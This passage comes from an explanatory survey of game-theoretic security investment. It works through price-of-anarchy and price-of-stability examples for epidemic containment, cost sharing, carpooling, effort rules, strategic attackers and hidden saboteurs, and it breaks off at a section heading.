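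The conflict disappears if the player whose protection matters most would also lose enough by going unprotected. *Equilibria in Epidemic Containment Games* (Saha, Adiga and Vullikanti, 2014) studies an infection that people can catch repeatedly. The infection dies out quickly if the largest eigenvalue of the network of unprotected nodes, a measure of how densely they are connected, is below the recovery rate divided by the transmission rate. An unprotected node's cost is lower than the cost of protection if the infection dies out in its component, and higher if it persists. In the lowest-cost outcome that stops the infection, every protected node is necessary. A node that dropped its protection would let the infection persist in its own component and would lose more than it saved. The optimum is therefore always an equilibrium.

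The game can still have very poor equilibria. On a star with 100 outer nodes, suppose the critical ratio of the two rates is 5.05. The infection then dies out if an unprotected centre has 25 unprotected neighbours, but not if it has 26. Protecting only the centre is an equilibrium, and so is protecting only 75 outer nodes. If unprotected nodes have no cost when the infection dies out, the price of anarchy is at least 75 while the price of stability is 1.

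### Paying for a neighbour's protection

Collins's remedy for the ring lets players contribute to one another's protection. Each node chooses how much to pay towards every node, including itself, and a node gets protection if the contributions to it add up to at least $C$. A player's cost is its total contributions plus its expected loss from infection. The social optimum does not change, because the contributions only redistribute the cost of protection among the players.

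In equilibrium, contributions to a node total either zero or exactly $C$, since any other amount would be partly wasted. Nobody pays for protection that does not shrink their own component. A protected node therefore never pays for anyone else, and only the node itself and the nodes in the stretches next to it pay for its protection.

With 200 protected computers on the ring, Collins divides the price of protecting each one among the fifty computers nearest to it, counting itself, so each pays $1/50 = 0.02$. An unprotected computer also expects to lose $49 \times 0.0004 = 0.0196$, for a total of 0.0396. If it stopped contributing, the protected computer would lose its protection and the unprotected stretch would grow to 99, making the expected loss $99 \times 0.0004 = 0.0396$, the same as its current total. The protected computer pays only 0.02 and would expect to lose 0.0396 if it withdrew.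 No computer can gain by paying the full price of protection, since that is 1. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability falls from 14.6 to 1.

This equilibrium is fragile because the unprotected contributors are indifferent between contributing and withdrawing. If protection cost slightly more than 1, they would each do better to withdraw. Collins's solution is to protect somewhat fewer computers. If 125 are protected, each bill is split among 80 computers, so withdrawing saves a computer 0.0125 but adds 0.032 to its expected loss. This remains an equilibrium unless the price of protection rises above 2.56, and its social cost is 437, about 11% above the optimum.

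Dividing the bills differently makes the optimum robust. Suppose each of the 200 protected computers shares its bill with every computer in the two adjoining stretches, so that 99 computers split each bill. An unprotected computer then contributes about 0.01 toward the protected computer at each end of its stretch. Withdrawing one contribution saves it 0.01 but adds 0.02 to its expected loss, so it strictly prefers to pay.

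Under either division in Collins's game, if one contributor fails to pay, the computer goes unprotected and the others' money is wasted. If each contributor independently forgot to pay 1% of the time, about 40% of the chosen computers would lack protection when fifty people share the bill, and about 63% when 99 do. Spreading the bill more widely gives people a stronger reason to pay but makes the arrangement more vulnerable to mistakes.

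Cost sharing does not remove the bad equilibria. When only four computers have protection, no player's cost is above 1, so no player gains by paying the full price of 1 to protect another computer. A smaller contribution achieves nothing unless others join in. The price of anarchy on the ring therefore stays at about 25.5. However, cost sharing does allow the players to sustain the optimum if they expect the others to pay, whereas without it the optimum was unstable whatever they expected of one another.

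On the star, cost sharing works whenever protecting the centre is worth the price. With 100 computers and $L = 1$, each outer owner would contribute up to 0.99 to protect the centre, and the centre's owner would contribute up to 1. Together they could raise 99.01, which is the price at which a planner would stop protecting the centre.

*Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks where being connected is a benefit. In its example, local organisations run emergency radio relays after an earthquake. Everyone benefits from the largest connected set of relays, but only those who keep a relay running share the cost. Switching off one relay in a ring of eight leaves seven connected, while switching off one of the middle two in a line of eight leaves only four connected. If every connected relay is worth the same to an operator, an operator in the middle of the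 line would accept a charge four times as high as an operator in the ring would before withdrawing. The line can therefore raise more from its operators than the ring, even though both provide the same service, because losing one relay can disconnect several others.

### Goods that a buyer can share with only a few

The loss in the star can be so large because protecting one computer helps 99 others. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* limits how many people one purchase can help. In its example, commuters either drive or get a lift. A driver has $k$ empty seats and must offer them to $k$ people on the route, or to everyone on it if there are fewer than $k$. Driving costs $c < 1$, and being stranded costs 1. The links run in one direction because a driver may pass someone's home without that person passing the driver's.

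Suppose $k = 2$ and seven commuters form a tree. Ann can pick up Ben and Cara, each of whom can pick up two more people. Nobody can pick up Ann, so she drives and offers lifts to Ben and Cara, who leave their cars at home. The other four have no lift and must drive, which makes five cars. Three would be enough if Ben and Cara drove too, but they already have a way to get to work. As in the star, the people who could help others most have too little reason of their own to do so.

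The ratio here is $5/3$. With two more levels in the tree, the only equilibrium has 21 cars and the optimum has 11. As the tree grows, the ratio approaches 2, and for general $k$ it approaches $k$. The price of stability over all networks with a pure equilibrium is therefore at least $k$. The same paper proves that it is at most $k + 1/(k+1)$, or about 2.33 for two empty seats.

A car carries at most $k + 1$ people, so the optimum needs at least $n/(k+1)$ cars. This proves the upper bound unless almost everyone drives in the best equilibrium. In that case, few useful lifts can remain, since otherwise some driver could carry another and create an equilibrium with fewer cars. The optimum therefore cannot be much better than the best equilibrium.

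The paper conjectures that the price of stability is exactly $k$, as it is for $k = 1$. The conference version, published in March 2026, still leaves only this case open. Deciding whether a given network has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete for every $k$, although a network without directed cycles always has one.

The worst pure equilibrium is not much worse than the best one can be. The price of anarchy is exactly $k + 1$, where $k$ is the number of empty seats per car, and the ratio approaches this value when all drivers offer their seats to the same $k$ people. For example, if thirty commuters can all pick one another up and each car has two empty seats, 28 may drive when ten drivers would be enough.

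Counting mixed equilibria raises the price of stability to $k + 1$ as well. Adding equilibria to a game can never make its best one worse, but the mixed figure also covers networks with no pure equilibrium. Three commuters in a ring, each able to pick up only the next, are an example with $k = 1$. In the only equilibrium, each drives with probability $1 - c$ and has an expected cost of $c$, for a total of $3c$. Two cars would be enough, at a cost of $2c$, so the ratio is $3/2$, and it approaches 2 on longer rings with an odd number of people.

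## Graded investment: how much effort each player puts in

In the games so far, each player either buys protection or doesn't. But many precautions vary in amount, such as the hours a firm spends patching its machines or reviewing its code. When players choose how much effort to put in, both ratios depend heavily on how their efforts combine.

### Sum, minimum or maximum

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, used three rules from earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer for how individual efforts determine safety. If one wall defends a city, safety may depend on the sum of the builders' efforts (total effort) or on the wall's lowest point (weakest link). If there are several walls, safety may depend only on the highest (best shot). Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, give examples from computing. The speed of a file transfer spread over many machines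 depends on their total effort. One weak password can let an intruder into a whole company (weakest link). A document survives censorship as long as one machine keeps a copy safe (best shot).

Suppose that each of $n$ players chooses an effort $x_i$ at a price of 1 per unit and pays

$$x_i + L e^{-X},$$

where $X$ is the sum, minimum or maximum of all the efforts. Each additional unit of $X$ cuts everyone's expected loss by 63%.

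Under total effort, a player who adds a little effort changes its own cost at the rate $1 - Le^{-X}$. If $X$ is below $\ln L$, everyone would gain by doing more, and if it is above, anyone who contributes would gain by doing less. Every equilibrium therefore has $X = \ln L$, however the players divide it. Each player then loses 1, so the social cost is $n + \ln L$. A planner counts all $n$ losses and chooses $X = \ln(nL)$, at a cost of $1 + \ln(nL)$. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are both

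$$\frac{n + \ln L}{1 + \ln(nL)}.$$

With $n = 10$ and $L = 100$, the equilibrium has a cost of 14.6 and the optimum 7.9, a ratio of 1.85. Allowing mixed strategies doesn't change this, because a player's cost always has a single lowest point, so a player never benefits from randomising. The next table also uses $L = 100$.

| Players | Total effort in equilibrium | Optimal total effort | Both ratios |
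|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 11.5 | 80.3 |

New players add nothing to the total effort, because each cares only about its own loss. The ratio therefore grows roughly like $n/\ln n$.

One player may supply all 4.6 units while the others supply none. Varian shows that if the players differ, this free-riding is the only equilibrium, and the player with the most to gain per unit of cost supplies all the effort. A planner might choose a different player. Suppose player 1 can lose 100 and pays 1 per unit of effort, while player 2 can lose 300 and pays 2. Player 2 gains more per unit of cost, so it supplies 5.0 units, and the social cost is 12.7. A planner would have player 1 supply 6.0 units, for a social cost of 7.0. The ratio of these costs is 1.81, compared with 1.05 for two identical players.

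The weakest-link rule removes free-riding, since a player who does less than the others lowers its own safety as much as theirs, but it creates many equilibria. No player gains by exceeding the minimum, so any common effort between 0 and $\ln L$ is an equilibrium. With identical players, the highest equilibrium is optimal. In the lowest, each player's total cost is 100, compared with 5.6 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 17.8 for any number of players.

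Under best shot, one player supplies 4.6 units and the rest free-ride. There are $n$ such equilibria, one for each possible contributor.

| Rule, with $n = 10$ and $L = 100$ | Pure equilibria | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Any division of 4.6 units | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Weakest link | The same effort from everyone, from 0 to 4.6 | 1 | 17.8 |
| Best shot | 4.6 units from one player | 1.85 | 1.85 |

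### Which weakest-link equilibrium to expect

Varian considers the highest weakest-link equilibrium the natural one to expect, because every player prefers it. Grossklags and colleagues are less optimistic about large groups, since one careless player can lower the minimum effort. If each of 300 players has an independent 1% chance of making no effort, the minimum is zero about 95% of the time.

Even the best weakest-link equilibrium can be inefficient if effort costs some players more than others. Suppose each unit of effort costs nine of the ten players 1 and the last player 10. The last player stops at 2.3 units and the others have no reason to go further, so the social cost in equilibrium is at least 144. A planner would set everyone's effort at 4.0 units, based on the average cost per unit, which gives a social cost of 94. The price of stability is therefore 1.52.

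If a system needs all its parts to work, its reliability is the product of theirs, which can be far lower than that of its weakest part. *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) studies components in series, where each owner decides whether to repair their own component. The price of anarchy can grow exponentially with the number of components. Suppose ten components each work with probability 1/2 unless repaired, and every owner loses 1 if the system fails. Repairing just one component raises the chance that the system works from 1/1,024 to 1/512. If a repair costs 1/1,024, no owner gains by being the only one to repair, so repairing nothing is an equilibrium. The owners' total expected cost is then over 1,000 times what it would be if they all repaired.

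### A private alternative to protection

Grossklags and colleagues also let players spend money on self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces a player's own loss and helps nobody else. Suppose each of ten players expects to lose 100 without any precautions, full protection costs 20, and backups that prevent the whole loss cost 50. In their total-effort game, safety depends on the average protection, so a player who protects fully reduces its own expected loss by only 10. This is less than the 20 it would spend, so nobody protects and everyone buys backups. Both ratios are $50/20 = 2.5$. Without backups they would be 5, so self-insurance can limit the damage from free-riding.

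With the same prices and the weakest-link rule, everyone buying backups is still an equilibrium, but so is everyone protecting fully. The price of anarchy stays at 2.5 and the price of stability falls to 1.

For best shot, Grossklags and colleagues report that no equilibrium includes protection, because once one player protects, the others free-ride. This is true only if all players must act alike. One protector and nine free-riders form an equilibrium, since the protector pays 20 and would pay 50 for backups if it stopped. This outcome is also optimal.

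The players still have to agree on who protects. If they cannot, they may end up in the mixed equilibrium, where each protects with probability about 0.16. Each player's expected cost is then 20, and the social cost is ten times the optimum. Nobody protects about one time in six.

Free-riding can leave players worse off than if each had expected no help from the other. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, analyse two players whose common system is safe if at least one of their protective measures works. Suppose a measure that works with probability $x$ costs $x^2$, and each player loses 1 if both measures fail. In equilibrium each player chooses $x = 1/3$, at an expected cost of 0.56. If each instead assumes the worst, that the other will do nothing, both choose $x = 1/2$ and the expected cost to each falls to 0.50, which is the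 social optimum. The advantage of assuming the worst disappears when protection costs little relative to the loss, because cautious players then duplicate each other's work.

### Bounds from the strength of influence

Under total effort, a unit of effort from any player helps all players equally. On most networks, some players help others a lot and some hardly at all. Jiang, Anantharam and Walrand (2011), in *How Bad Are Selfish Investments in Network Security?*, bound the price of anarchy for any pattern of influence.

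In their effective-investment model, a player's expected loss depends on a weighted sum of everyone's effort. Let $\beta_{ki}$ be the value to player $i$ of money that player $k$ spends, relative to money that $i$ spends itself. Then

$$\text{PoA} \le \max_k \Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne k} \beta_{ki}\Big).$$

For total effort with identical players, every $\beta_{ki}$ is 1 and the bound is $n$.

The proof needs losses that are convex, meaning that additional effort has diminishing returns. Measure effort in money, and call the right-hand side $Q$. Let $\bar x$ be an equilibrium, $x^*$ an optimum and $f_i$ player $i$'s expected loss. Let $m_k$ be the rate at which more spending by player $k$ would reduce everyone's losses at $\bar x$. No player can save more than 1 by spending 1 more on itself, or it would do so. It therefore saves at most $\beta_{ki}$ when $k$ spends 1 more, which means that $m_k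 \le Q$. A player who already invests saves exactly 1 on its last unit, so $m_k \ge 1$ for everyone who invests. By convexity, losses cannot fall faster on the way from $\bar x$ to $x^*$ than these initial rates imply:

$$\sum_i f_i(x^*) \;\ge\; \sum_i f_i(\bar x) + \sum_k m_k \bar x_k - \sum_k m_k x^*_k \;\ge\; C(\bar x) - Q\sum_k x^*_k.$$

Rearranging gives $C(\bar x) \le \sum_i f_i(x^*) + Q \sum_k x^*_k \le Q\,C(x^*)$.

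In the exponential example with ten players, the ratio of 1.85 is far below the bound of 10, but other loss functions come close to the bound. Suppose each of ten players starts with an expected loss of 99, and every unit of total effort up to 100 reduces each player's loss by 0.99. A unit costs 1, which is more than it saves the player who buys it, so nobody buys any and the social cost is 990. Buying 100 units would eliminate all losses at a cost of 100, so the ratio is 9.9.

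In the bad-traffic model, players harm one another through the messages they exchange, and a player's firewall filters incoming and outgoing messages equally well. Let $d_{ji}$ be the damage that $j$'s traffic would do to $i$ if all of it were harmful. The bound is

$$\text{PoA} \le 1 + \max_{i \ne j} \frac{d_{ji}}{d_{ij}}.$$

A better firewall at $i$ protects both $i$ and $j$ from their exchange, each in proportion to the damage it could suffer. If the two players in every pair could suffer equal damage, the price of anarchy is at most 2, however many players there are.

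The bound is high when one side of a pair has much more to lose than the other. Suppose a supplier and a bank expect to lose 0.99 and 49.50, respectively, from their exchange. Either could remove all the danger with one unit of effort, which would cost the supplier 1 or the bank 50. Neither does, so the social cost is 50.49, while the optimum is 1. The bound on their ratio is 51.

Both bounds assume that one player's effort never hurts another. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes a case where it does, in which firms overspend on defences that redirect attackers to others and spend too little on shared threat detection.

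### Repeated play and better technology

Players who meet repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, so Jiang and colleagues also compared the social optimum with the best outcome that repeated play can sustain. In the exponential example with ten players, each player's cost is 0.79 per round if they split the optimal effort equally. A player who stopped contributing would have a cost of only 0.20 in that round, but if the others then reverted to the equal-effort equilibrium, its cost would be 1.46 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore stable if players value each round at least 47% as much as the one before.

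Repeating the game does not help if one player's effort affects the others but theirs does not affect it. Suppose one provider's effort protects itself and nine customers, while each customer's effort protects only that customer. In equilibrium, the provider supplies 4.6 units and the customers none. As before, the social cost is 14.6, compared with 7.9 at the optimum. The customers cannot reward the provider with more effort or punish it with less, so it behaves the same in every round. Only payments or penalties could change its choice, and *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) discusses such mechanisms.

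Jiang and colleagues also found that better technology alone may not make up for poor incentives. Suppose a unit of effort becomes $a$ times as effective, so that the loss is $Le^{-aX}$. Selfish players do as well as a planner could with the old technology only once $a$ reaches 1.93 for ten players, or about 10.5 for 100. The new technology also does little to close the gap with the planner, because a planner would benefit from it too. At $a = 1.93$, the ratio for ten players is still 1.78.

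### Moving first

A player who commits to an effort level first can choose to free-ride on the others. Suppose that in a two-player total-effort game, player 1 can lose 120 and player 2 can lose 100. If they choose simultaneously, player 1 supplies all the effort, 4.79 units. If player 1 moves first, it can commit to zero, knowing that player 2 will then supply 4.61. Player 1's cost falls from 5.79 to 1.20, but the ratio of total cost to the optimum rises from 1.04 to 1.06. Varian proved that sequential moves never raise reliability in the two-player total-effort game, and recommended letting the player with less to gain per unit of cost go first. Sequential moves help under the weakest-link rule, because the first player knows that the second will match its effort up to a point, so only the best equilibrium remains.

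*Interdependent Security Games in the Stackelberg Style* (Huang, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2023) models several defenders who move first and an attacker who responds. In the model, stronger defences make the attacker try harder. The defenders anticipate this, so additional effort looks less worthwhile to them. If their influence on one another is weak compared with the attacker's effect, they all invest less than they would with simultaneous moves. They also free-ride less, measured by how much each reduces its effort because it has allies.

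Defenders who relied heavily on others, whom Huang and colleagues call exposed free-riders, may have to invest more. Suppose a provider's effort counts half as much for a customer as the customer's own, and the attacker harms only the provider directly. For one choice of parameters in their formulas, moving first lowers the provider's effort from 13.0 to 11.3 and raises the customer's from 3.5 to 4.3. The customer is worse off and the provider gains nothing. The attacker's effort falls slightly in this example, but it can rise if the customer depends heavily enough on the provider.

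### Which positions invest too little

On a network where effort helps only direct neighbours, the total-effort game can have several equilibria with very different social costs. Take a star with one centre and nine outer players, again with $L = 100$. In one equilibrium, the centre supplies 4.6 units, the outer players need no more protection and supply nothing, and the social cost is 14.6. In another, each outer player supplies 4.6 units, which gives the centre more than enough protection, so it supplies nothing and the social cost is 50.4. At the optimum, the centre supplies 6.9 units and the social cost is 7.9, so the price of stability is 1.85 and the price of anarchy is 6.4.

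The worse equilibrium uses six times as much effort as the optimum, but the wrong players supply it. In both equilibria, some players contribute fully and the rest contribute nothing. According to *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015), total-effort games on networks always have an equilibrium of this kind.

Other models differ on whether well-connected players invest more. In *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection* (2015), only players with at least a certain number of connections invest. In the simulations in *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), central nodes of artificial networks invest more when failures seldom spread, but this pattern largely disappears when failures spread easily. On power networks, a node that connects a chain of others to the rest of the grid bears most of the cost of defending them. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments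 in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) shows that players who misjudge probabilities can add to the waste by shifting investment away from critical parts of a network.

A player who invests more than others may still invest too little. In the star's better equilibrium, only the centre invests, but extra spending there would initially reduce losses by 10 per unit, compared with 2 per unit for an outer player. Finding such shortfalls on a real network requires computing its equilibrium, often many times with different costs. In *BRAID*, Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict equilibrium efforts for up to 200 players. Its average error was below 2%, and it was up to 43 times faster than the usual step-by-step method.

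## Attackers who choose their targets

Most of the threats discussed so far strike at random. A burglar or a hacker can instead look for the weakest or most valuable target, so one player's protection may divert the attack to another player. Players can therefore spend too much on protection as well as too little.

### Sending the attack next door

Suppose a burglar is about to break into one of two neighbouring shops. A shop that is broken into loses 100. A guard costs 80 and stops any break-in. The burglar can see the guards and goes to a shop without one, picking at random if neither has a guard.

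| | Shop 2 has a guard | Shop 2 has none |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 has a guard | 80, 80 | 80, 100 |
| Shop 1 has none | 100, 80 | 50, 50 |

If neither shop has a guard, each expects to lose 50. A shop that hires one raises its neighbour's expected loss to 100, so protection has a negative externality here. Having no guards is optimal, with a total cost of 100, and is an equilibrium. Having two guards is also an equilibrium, with a total cost of 160, because a shop that dismissed its guard would certainly be the target. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 1.6.

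The good equilibrium disappears if shops can hire guards for part of the time and the burglar learns the schedules and goes to the shop with less cover. If both shops have the same partial cover, either can send the burglar next door by adding a little more. Each keeps adding cover until both have full-time guards, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1.6. With $n$ shops, the guards cost $80n$ and the burglar would still take only 100 if no shop hired guards, so both ratios are $0.8n$. *Multidefender Security Games* proves that the price of anarchy in games of this kind grows linearly with the number of defenders.

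If a guard costs, say, 125, which is more than the loss, no pure equilibrium exists. With full cover, a shop would rather dismiss its guard, and with less than full cover it would rather outbid its neighbour. The paper therefore uses approximate equilibria. By its formulas, two shops would each have a guard 80% of the time, neither could save more than 10 by switching, and the total cost would be 2.2 times the optimum.

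### When protection both helps and harms

Unlike guards in a shop, protection on a computer network can stop an infection from spreading as well as divert an attacker, so its overall effect on others may be good or bad. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, separate a player's effect on its own risk from its effect on everyone else's. Each player chooses the probability that it is immune, at a rising marginal cost. An attacker infects one player, and the infection spreads along links through everyone who is not immune.

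If the attacker picks at random, players ignore the infections that pass through them to others, as in the earlier games with graded effort. They therefore invest too little on symmetric networks, and on every network if marginal costs rise steeply enough. The shortfall is greatest for gatekeepers, players who lie on every path between many pairs of others. Their incentive to invest depends on how well other gatekeepers shield them, while a planner would base their investment on how many players they shield.

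A strategic attacker sees all the investments and then chooses the probability $\varphi_i$ of attacking each player $i$. It wants to infect as many players as possible, but aiming has a cost of $\tfrac{\theta}{2}\sum_i \varphi_i^2$, so a precise attack has a higher cost than a scattered one. Without this cost, players may outbid each other as the shops did, and a pure equilibrium may not exist. A player who invests more becomes a less rewarding target, so the attack shifts towards others, who then have a reason to invest more too. Acemoglu and colleagues call this an arms race, and trace the idea that precautions can shift harm to others to a 1992 paper by de Meza and Gould.

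Whether players invest too much depends on how easily the attacker can aim. If every player is linked to every other, they always invest too little when $\theta$ is at least 1, because the attack is then close to random. They can invest too much when $\theta$ is smaller. In an example with two linked players, each chooses an immunity of 0.66 in equilibrium, compared with 0.63 at the optimum. Under the example's cost function, this raises the social cost by less than half a percent.

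A strategic attacker can also make a player invest less than a random attacker would. Suppose a player connects several branches of a tree. If it invests more, the damage falls most for attacks that start in small branches, because most of their victims lie on the other side of that player. The attacker therefore shifts towards large branches. If the players in those branches are also closer to the connecting player, investing more would bring the attack nearer to it, so it invests less.

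### How sharing changes the balance

*Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) showed that even against a strategic attacker, players are more likely to invest too little the more they depend on one another. In the model, each of $n$ players owns a confidential document, and copies of it cross each link with probability $p$. An attacker breaks into one player and steals every document stored there. Losing a document costs its owner 1, and reducing the chance of a successful break-in by $q$ costs $q^2/2$ in the simplest case.

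Let $D$ be the expected number of documents that each player holds. If all players have equivalent positions, the planner's choice is $q = D/n$ against either kind of attacker. Selfish players choose $1/n$ against a random attacker. Against a strategic one whose cost of aiming is half the sum of the squared attack probabilities, they choose

$$q = \frac{(n-D)D + 1}{(n-D)D + n}.$$

This attacker measures its gain in stolen documents rather than in the share of players it hits, so the same cost of aiming restrains it less than in the previous model. The table applies these formulas to a ring of five players. Each game has only one pure equilibrium, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are equal.

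| Chance that a document crosses a link | Optimal $q$ | $q$ against a random attacker | Both ratios | $q$ against a strategic attacker | Both ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.005 | 0.58 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 0.31 | 1.43 |

When players share little, diverting the attack protects a player's document well, and everyone overspends. Diverting it helps little when they share a lot, because the next target probably has a copy too. In the two lower rows, the strategic attacker brings players closer to the optimum, because the fear of being singled out partly makes up for their neglect of others. Players switch from investing too much to investing too little at $p \approx 0.57$ on this ring, and at about 0.31 if all five players are linked to one another.

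Over-investment can be very wasteful. On a ring of 1,000 players with $p = 0.5$, each player holds only about three documents, so the optimal $q$ is 0.003. Players choose 0.75, and the social cost is 94 times the optimum. If all 1,000 players are linked to one another, they invest far too little, but the social cost is only about twice the optimum.

### Attack and defence at the same time

In the models so far, the attacker moves after seeing the defences. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) adds an attacker to Kunreuther and Heal's model and has everyone choose simultaneously. The attacker can strike at most one player. If protection is worth buying for a player who knows it is the target, and attacking an unprotected player is worth the cost, then no pure equilibrium exists. If the attacker had a fixed target, that player would protect itself, and the attacker would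 switch targets or give up. If the attacker gave up, nobody would buy protection, and attacking would be worthwhile again.

In a mixed equilibrium, each side randomizes so that the other is indifferent between its options. Suppose two companies each lose 100 in a successful attack. An attack on an unprotected company succeeds there with probability 0.6 and spreads to the other company with probability 0.3. Protection costs 18 and stops only attacks that start at the company that buys it. The attacker gains whatever the companies lose and pays 9 to attack.

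Chan and colleagues' formulas give each company a 0.9 probability of protecting itself. An attack then gains the attacker $0.1 \times (60+30) = 9$ on average, which equals the cost of attacking. The attacker strikes each company with probability 0.3, so protection is worth $0.3 \times 60 = 18$, which equals its price. The companies' total expected cost is 37.8.

The price of anarchy depends on what the planner controls. If the planner could also choose the attacker's action, the lowest cost would be zero and the ratio infinite. If the planner can only commit the companies to a policy that the attacker sees, it can have each company protect itself slightly more than 90% of the time. The attacker then has nothing to gain from attacking, the total cost is about 32.4, and the ratio is 1.17. The companies buy almost the same amount of protection in equilibrium as under this policy, but in equilibrium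 attacks have to continue, because without them neither company would have a reason to buy protection.

Chan and colleagues found that when protection stops only direct attacks, a player at risk of attack protects itself more often, other things being equal, if its failure would do more harm to its neighbours. It does so because that harm makes it a more attractive target, even though it doesn't care about its neighbours. By contrast, in Kearns and Ortiz's airline simulation, where the risk was random, the carriers best placed to pass on bombs invested the least in security.

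Chan and colleagues also simulated a map of the internet with about 27,000 networks, this time with protection that blocked most passed-on attacks too. With one set of assumed costs, no network bought protection. The attacker targeted about a thousand networks, mostly ones with few or no outgoing links, so each of these faced a roughly 0.1% risk of direct attack. Protection cost 0.1% of the loss from an attack, so it was not worth buying.

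### Many attackers and one protector

Mavronicolas, Philippou and Spirakis (2005), in *A graph-theoretic network security game*, model a network in which several attackers each choose a node, and a single protector, such as a security program, can cover only a limited part of the network. They proved upper and lower bounds on the price of anarchy that are both linear in the number of nodes.

Suppose 100 computers form a ring, ten attackers each pick one at random, and the protector can cover two neighbouring computers. The protector divides the ring into 50 pairs and picks one at random, since attackers would avoid any pair that it always covered. Neither the protector nor any attacker can do better by switching strategies. The protector catches each attacker with probability 1/50, so it catches 0.2 of the ten on average. The ratio of all ten attackers to this average is 50, and it would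 be 100 with twice as many computers.

This ratio measures the protector's success rather than the players' total cost, so it is not directly comparable with the other prices of anarchy here. There is only one defender, so none of the loss comes from defenders failing to coordinate. The ratio grows because the same small amount of protection has to cover a larger network. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the same need to randomise in Colonel Blotto games, where two sides divide limited resources among several contests. An opponent who can predict a fixed allocation can exploit it.

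### Building a network before the attack

*Strategic Network Formation with Attack and Immunization* (Goyal and colleagues, 2015) studies a game in which players also choose whom to connect to. Each player can buy links to others and immunisation for itself. An attacker then strikes, and the infection destroys every unprotected player it can reach through other unprotected players. A survivor's benefit grows with the number of players it can still reach, so links are valuable even though they also spread the infection.

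If all $n$ players could reach one another, their total benefit would be about $n^2$. Goyal and colleagues proved, for several kinds of attacker, that any equilibrium with at least one link and one immunised player is connected. It has fewer than twice as many links as a nonempty equilibrium of the same game without an attacker, and its total welfare is at least $n^2 - O(n^{5/3})$. The bound on the shortfall, as a share of $n^2$, shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, so with 1,000 times as many players it is a tenth as large.

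The result depends on the conditions on links and immunisation. If a link costs more than the benefit of reaching one more player, a network with no links is also an equilibrium, because a player who bought links to isolated players would pay more than they gained. Total welfare in this network is at most $n$, so the worst equilibrium is worse than the optimum by a factor of order $n$, although the best can be close to optimal. If immunisation is too expensive for anyone to buy, the network breaks into fragments. According to Goyal and colleagues, new fragmented equilibria arise only if the price of links or immunisation grows with the population.

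Welfare can also be near $n^2$ even when players waste some of their spending. With 1,000 players, the benefits are worth about a million, so if each player wasted 5 on unnecessary links or immunisation, welfare would fall by only half a percent. When Goyal and colleagues had over 100 people play the game, the players built a network that was close to an equilibrium.

*Network Formation under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread* (2019) drops immunisation from the model. The attack starts at random and crosses each link only with some probability. Every sparse equilibrium with at least one link then has welfare of order $n^2$. This guarantee is weaker because welfare could stay a fixed fraction below the optimum even as the network grows, but it shows that players can sustain a large network without immunisation if infections often fail to spread.

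### Diversion in AI-assisted attacks

Two papers from 2026 apply the idea of diversion to AI. *The Adversarial Discount* proves results only for one attacker and one defender who invest in AI tools. For instance, a defender can offset the disadvantage of having many systems to protect by sharing threat information between them. The paper's claim that several defenders would overspend on diverting attacks relies on Acemoglu and colleagues' argument, and the paper acknowledges that it does not derive an equilibrium with several defenders.

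Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study financial firms whose AI agents, systems that take actions such as moving funds, all run on the same underlying model. In their mathematical model, better detection leads an attacker with a fixed amount of effort to shift it towards irreversible kinds of harm, rather than towards other firms. They conclude that firms exposed to contagion invest too little in prevention. They derive these results from their assumptions, using illustrative numbers that are not calibrated to real markets.

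## Malice, friendship and misjudged risk

The attackers in the previous section came from outside the game. But players may also be malicious, care about their friends, or misjudge their risk, and any of these can change which outcomes are stable. Some of the ratios researchers use for such players compare one equilibrium with another instead of with the optimum, so they are not prices of anarchy.

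### Hidden saboteurs

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) studies the inoculation game on a grid with $s$ selfish players and $b$ malicious ones. A malicious player pretends to be protected but is not. The social cost counts only the selfish players, since a malicious player could otherwise raise it by hurting itself. A Byzantine Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no selfish player can lower its perceived cost, which depends on what it knows about the malicious players.

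The price of Byzantine anarchy, $\text{PoB}(b)$, is the cost of the worst such equilibrium divided by the optimal cost when everyone cooperates, maximised over all instances. The price of malice is

$$\text{PoM}(b) = \frac{\text{PoB}(b)}{\text{PoB}(0)}.$$

It therefore compares two worst cases, one with saboteurs and one without.

Suppose the selfish players don't know that there are any saboteurs. Take a grid of 100 by 100 computers, where protection costs 1 and an infection costs 100, and let every second column be protected. Each unprotected column has 100 computers, which makes their owners indifferent between protecting them and not, so this is an equilibrium. Its social cost is 10,000. Now suppose one player in a thousand is malicious, so that ten of the computers that appear protected are not. These ten can join eleven unprotected columns into a component of 1,110 computers, which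 raises the social cost to 21,100.

In general, $b$ fakes can join $b+1$ components, and a component's expected loss grows with the square of its size. With the price of protection set to 1, the price of malice is of order

$$1 + \frac{b^2}{L} + \frac{b^3}{sL}$$

when $b$ is below $L/2 - 1$, and of order $L$ otherwise, according to Dabrowski (2006), in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy*. The last term exceeds the middle one only if the saboteurs outnumber the selfish players.

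### When fear helps

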